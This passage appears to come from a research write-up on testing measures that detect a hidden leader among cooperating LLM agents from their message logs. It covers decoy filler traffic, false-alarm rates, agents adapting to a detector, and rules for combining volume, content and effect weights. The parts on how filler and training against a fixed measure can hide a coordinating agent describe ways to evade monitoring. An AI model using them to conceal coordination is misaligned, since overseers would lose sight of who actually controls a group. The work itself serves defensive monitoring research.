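These probabilities show how often the analyst should use each measure, not how often the measure finds the leader. Degree works well in scale-free networks because the leader is almost certainly a hub, and a hub has so many links that its rank is hard to lower. In small-world networks, eigenvector centrality may do well because it depends on distant parts of the network that the leader can't control, but this dependence also makes it fragile when errors are random.

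The results for real networks were less consistent. Eigenvector centrality was the analyst's main choice in four of the six networks, including samples from Facebook and Google+, but the analyst never used it in the other two. The choice of measure also mattered less when the analyst wanted to limit the leader's influence as well as find the leader, with the best measure improving the analyst's result by less than 1%.

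The game does not test filler volume, because its links have no weights. It used artificial networks and networks of people, and PageRank was not among the options. An analyst with a message log can also compute all four measures quickly instead of committing to one, but deciding what to do when they disagree is harder.

### A test for agent logs

Testing leadership measures requires groups in which the experimenter knows who leads, and several existing experiments could provide them. Some of Fukui's groups had a visible leader whose prompt gave it the final decision, while others had a hidden leader or none. *COOP²* (2026) compares groups in which followers wait for a leader's message before planning with groups in which every agent broadcasts to all the others. In one *AgentsNet* (2025) task, agents elect a leader and succeed if exactly one of them says it has the role, though that agent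 doesn't then have to direct anything.

An experimenter could also plant an influential agent without appointing it coordinator. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed models in one group and found, across seven model families, that the group tended to adopt the opinion of the model with the most parameters, even though the task had no correct answer. One large model among several small ones should therefore have more influence than the others, even with the same prompt. Since appointed coordinators don't always lead, the experimenter should confirm which agent does by silencing each one in turn and rerunning the group.

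The next step is to add filler in at least three forms:

- **Even filler**, with the same amount on every pair of agents.
- **Uneven filler**, with most of it from one worker or a few.
- **Content-rich filler**, which reads like real work but isn't needed for the task.

Tests should increase the volume of both noise and adversarial traffic in steps, from a small fraction of the real traffic to many times as much. High volumes are realistic on open platforms. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found 228,684 posts on Moltbook over 17 days, about nine a minute, but describes coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts within minutes.

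Adding filler to a finished log is enough to test message counts, betweenness, PageRank and content filters. It can't test measures of effect, because the recipients never saw the added messages. To test those, the experimenter has to insert the filler while the agents are working. Testing timing measures requires several versions of the filler, because randomly timed messages add no transfer entropy but synchronized ones can add a lot.

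The results should include both rank correlation and top-$k$ recovery, the share of the true top $k$ agents that the measure still finds. Rank correlation alone can hide the error that matters most. If the top two of 100 agents swap places, the analyst names the wrong leader, but the rank correlation stays above 0.9999. In a group of ten, it would still be 0.99. For a group with one leader, $k$ should be 1.

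### False alarms in groups without a leader

Researchers should also run the same measures on leaderless groups with the same filler, to show how often they detect a leader that doesn't exist. One way to compare measures fairly is to set each one's threshold so that it detects a leader in 5% of leaderless groups, then report how many real leaders it finds. Venkatesh and colleagues used a 5% false-alarm rate this way for their attack detector.

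Estimating a measure's false-alarm rate requires many leaderless runs. With only 25, a measure whose true rate is 10% would raise no false alarms about 7% of the time. The measure must also be able to return no leader. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) labels the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers in its tests. A similar rule for leaders would name three in every group, including groups without a leader.

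A mistake in the analysis can also produce a false alarm. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) studied the logs of the German wiki that OpenAI agents had used as a message board. Its first analysis seemed to show that different agents coordinated their edits (p = 0.0005), but only because the program had kept only pairs of edits by different agents before testing whether such pairs were unusually common. All 2,286,667 pairs it tested were therefore by different agents, and the result would have been significant whatever the agents had done.

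In the corrected test, 88.55% of the pairs were by different agents, significantly less than chance would produce, because the agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. They may still have been cooperating, since about a third of the revisions contained language typical of messages relayed between agents, but the timing of edits was a poor way to detect it. Busy shared pages were also a problem, as including eight of them, among them the wiki's front page, increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Running the whole analysis on leaderless groups, or on logs with shuffled agent names, would help catch mistakes like these before anyone applies it to a real case.

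Parts of this test exist for language-model agents. Venkatesh and colleagues planted attacks at known agents and included normal runs. The Who&When benchmark tests whether a method can identify the agent that caused a failure. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a graph-based method identified the right agent in 50% to 69% of cases when it was also given the correct answer to the task. But an agent that causes a failure or starts an attack may not be the group's leader. No published test seems to add increasing amounts of filler to groups with known leaders and also measure false alarms in groups without leaders.

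### Testing again after agents adapt

A measure that passes these tests may still fail once agents have adapted to it. If training rewards agents for a low centralization score, they may learn whatever message patterns lower it, even if one agent still makes the decisions. Simulated filler can't reproduce this adaptation, because it contains only the patterns the experimenter thought of.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a measure misses the leader in 5% of groups. If the misses are independent, a developer who tries 20 versions of a team has a 64% chance of getting at least one whose leader the measure misses. If the developer keeps the version with the lowest score, it will probably be one of those. The developer may not intend to hide anyone and may just prefer teams that don't set off alarms. The 5% figure would no longer describe the teams in use.

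The experimenter should therefore fix the measure, train or select agents against it, and then test it again. A lower score after training could mean that the group has hidden its leader or that it no longer has one. Silencing each agent in turn and rerunning the group can help tell these apart, provided nobody used that test in training. Keeping one measure out of training entirely also provides an independent check.

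Nobody seems to have run such tests of leadership measures on language-model agents either. Venkatesh and colleagues leave it to future work to study attackers that adapt to their detector, and *How good are slop-vestigators?* mentions a contest between investigators and an opposing team only as an idea in its discussion.

### Combining weights

Each kind of weight fails in different conditions, so combining them might work better, but the result depends heavily on the rule used to combine them. In the symmetric case, every pair of agents exchanges 10 messages each way, and the workers' messages to one another are all filler. If each weight is scaled from 0 to 1, volume gives every link a 1. A good content filter might give real links 1 and decoy links 0.05, while a test of effects might give real links 1 and decoy links 0.

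The table shows the coordinator's share of total out-strength under four rules. The correct value is 0.50, and a value of 0.10 means the coordinator is indistinguishable from the other agents. The last two rules keep a link and give it a weight of 1 if enough of its three weights are above one half.

| Rule | All weights work | Filler fools the content filter | Effect test misses the real links |
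|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.50 | 0.50 | No links left |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Two of three agree | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| All three agree | 0.50 | 0.50 | No links left |

Multiplying a link's weights together removes the link if any of them is zero. This works well against filler that agents ignore, even if the filler fools the content filter. But if two agents send the same instruction, removing either link alone shows no effect, so multiplying deletes both real links. Giving links a small minimum weight would prevent this but let some filler back in.

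Averaging never loses a link because of one failure, but it always gives filler some weight. Volume is the main problem because the analyst can't use it to tell real links from decoys in the symmetric case. When content and effect both work, averaging only those two raises the coordinator's share from 0.21 to 0.45.

Requiring two of the three weights (volume, content and effect) to agree protects against a missed effect. But filler already scores high on volume, so if it also passes the content filter, it meets the requirement even when its effect weight is low.

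The same choice arises when each measure only classifies agents as leaders or non-leaders. Suppose three measures each identify 80% of leaders and wrongly flag 5% of other agents, with independent errors. Accepting a flag from any one measure finds 99% of leaders but wrongly flags 14% of other agents. Requiring at least two to agree finds 90% of leaders and wrongly flags 0.7% of other agents, while requiring all three finds only 51% of leaders.

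Venkatesh and colleagues report a similar drop when several answers all have to be right. In one setting, their system identified the agent where an attack began 86.0% of the time, the agent that amplified it most 80.7% and the agent that relayed it 73.4%, but all three only 50.9% of the time. In all six settings they report, the joint rate equals the product of the three separate rates. The errors may have been independent, or the researchers may have calculated the joint rates instead of counting the cases where all three answers were right.

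Their detector raises an alarm only if, among other signs, there is a strong enough path for the attack to spread along. Requiring such a path raised the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from 71.5% to 79.0%, but slightly lowered the share caught within five turns, from 74.6% to 74.3%.

Agreement between measures is much weaker evidence when they share the same errors. Message counts, betweenness and PageRank all use the same table of volumes, so agreement among the three can be no stronger evidence than one of them alone. Filtering messages by content and rerunning the recipient agents are more independent checks, but both can fail if the log omits the channel that the leader uses.

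### When volume and effect disagree

Combining volume and effect into one number loses information, because a difference between them can indicate filler or a leader. In the symmetric case, the coordinator and each of the workers send 90 messages. The coordinator has nine links with an effect and each worker has one, so the coordinator has nine times as much effect per message. An analyst who compares the two rankings learns who leads and that most of the workers' messages changed nothing.

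An agent that sends a lot but has little effect may be sending filler, while one that has a large effect with few messages may be leading quietly. Neither pattern proves an intention to deceive, because an agent may post files that nobody needs, or write one short warning that stops the whole group from making a mistake, without meaning to deceive anyone. In Murtuza's data, the agents with the most revisions and the highest centrality were a different group from those that wrote relay messages most often, so the most active agents may differ depending on which kind of activity is measured.

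The analyst needs to know how large the gap between volume and effect usually is in groups with no hidden leader. Chance alone will produce some gap, so the analyst should measure any surprisingly large effect again.
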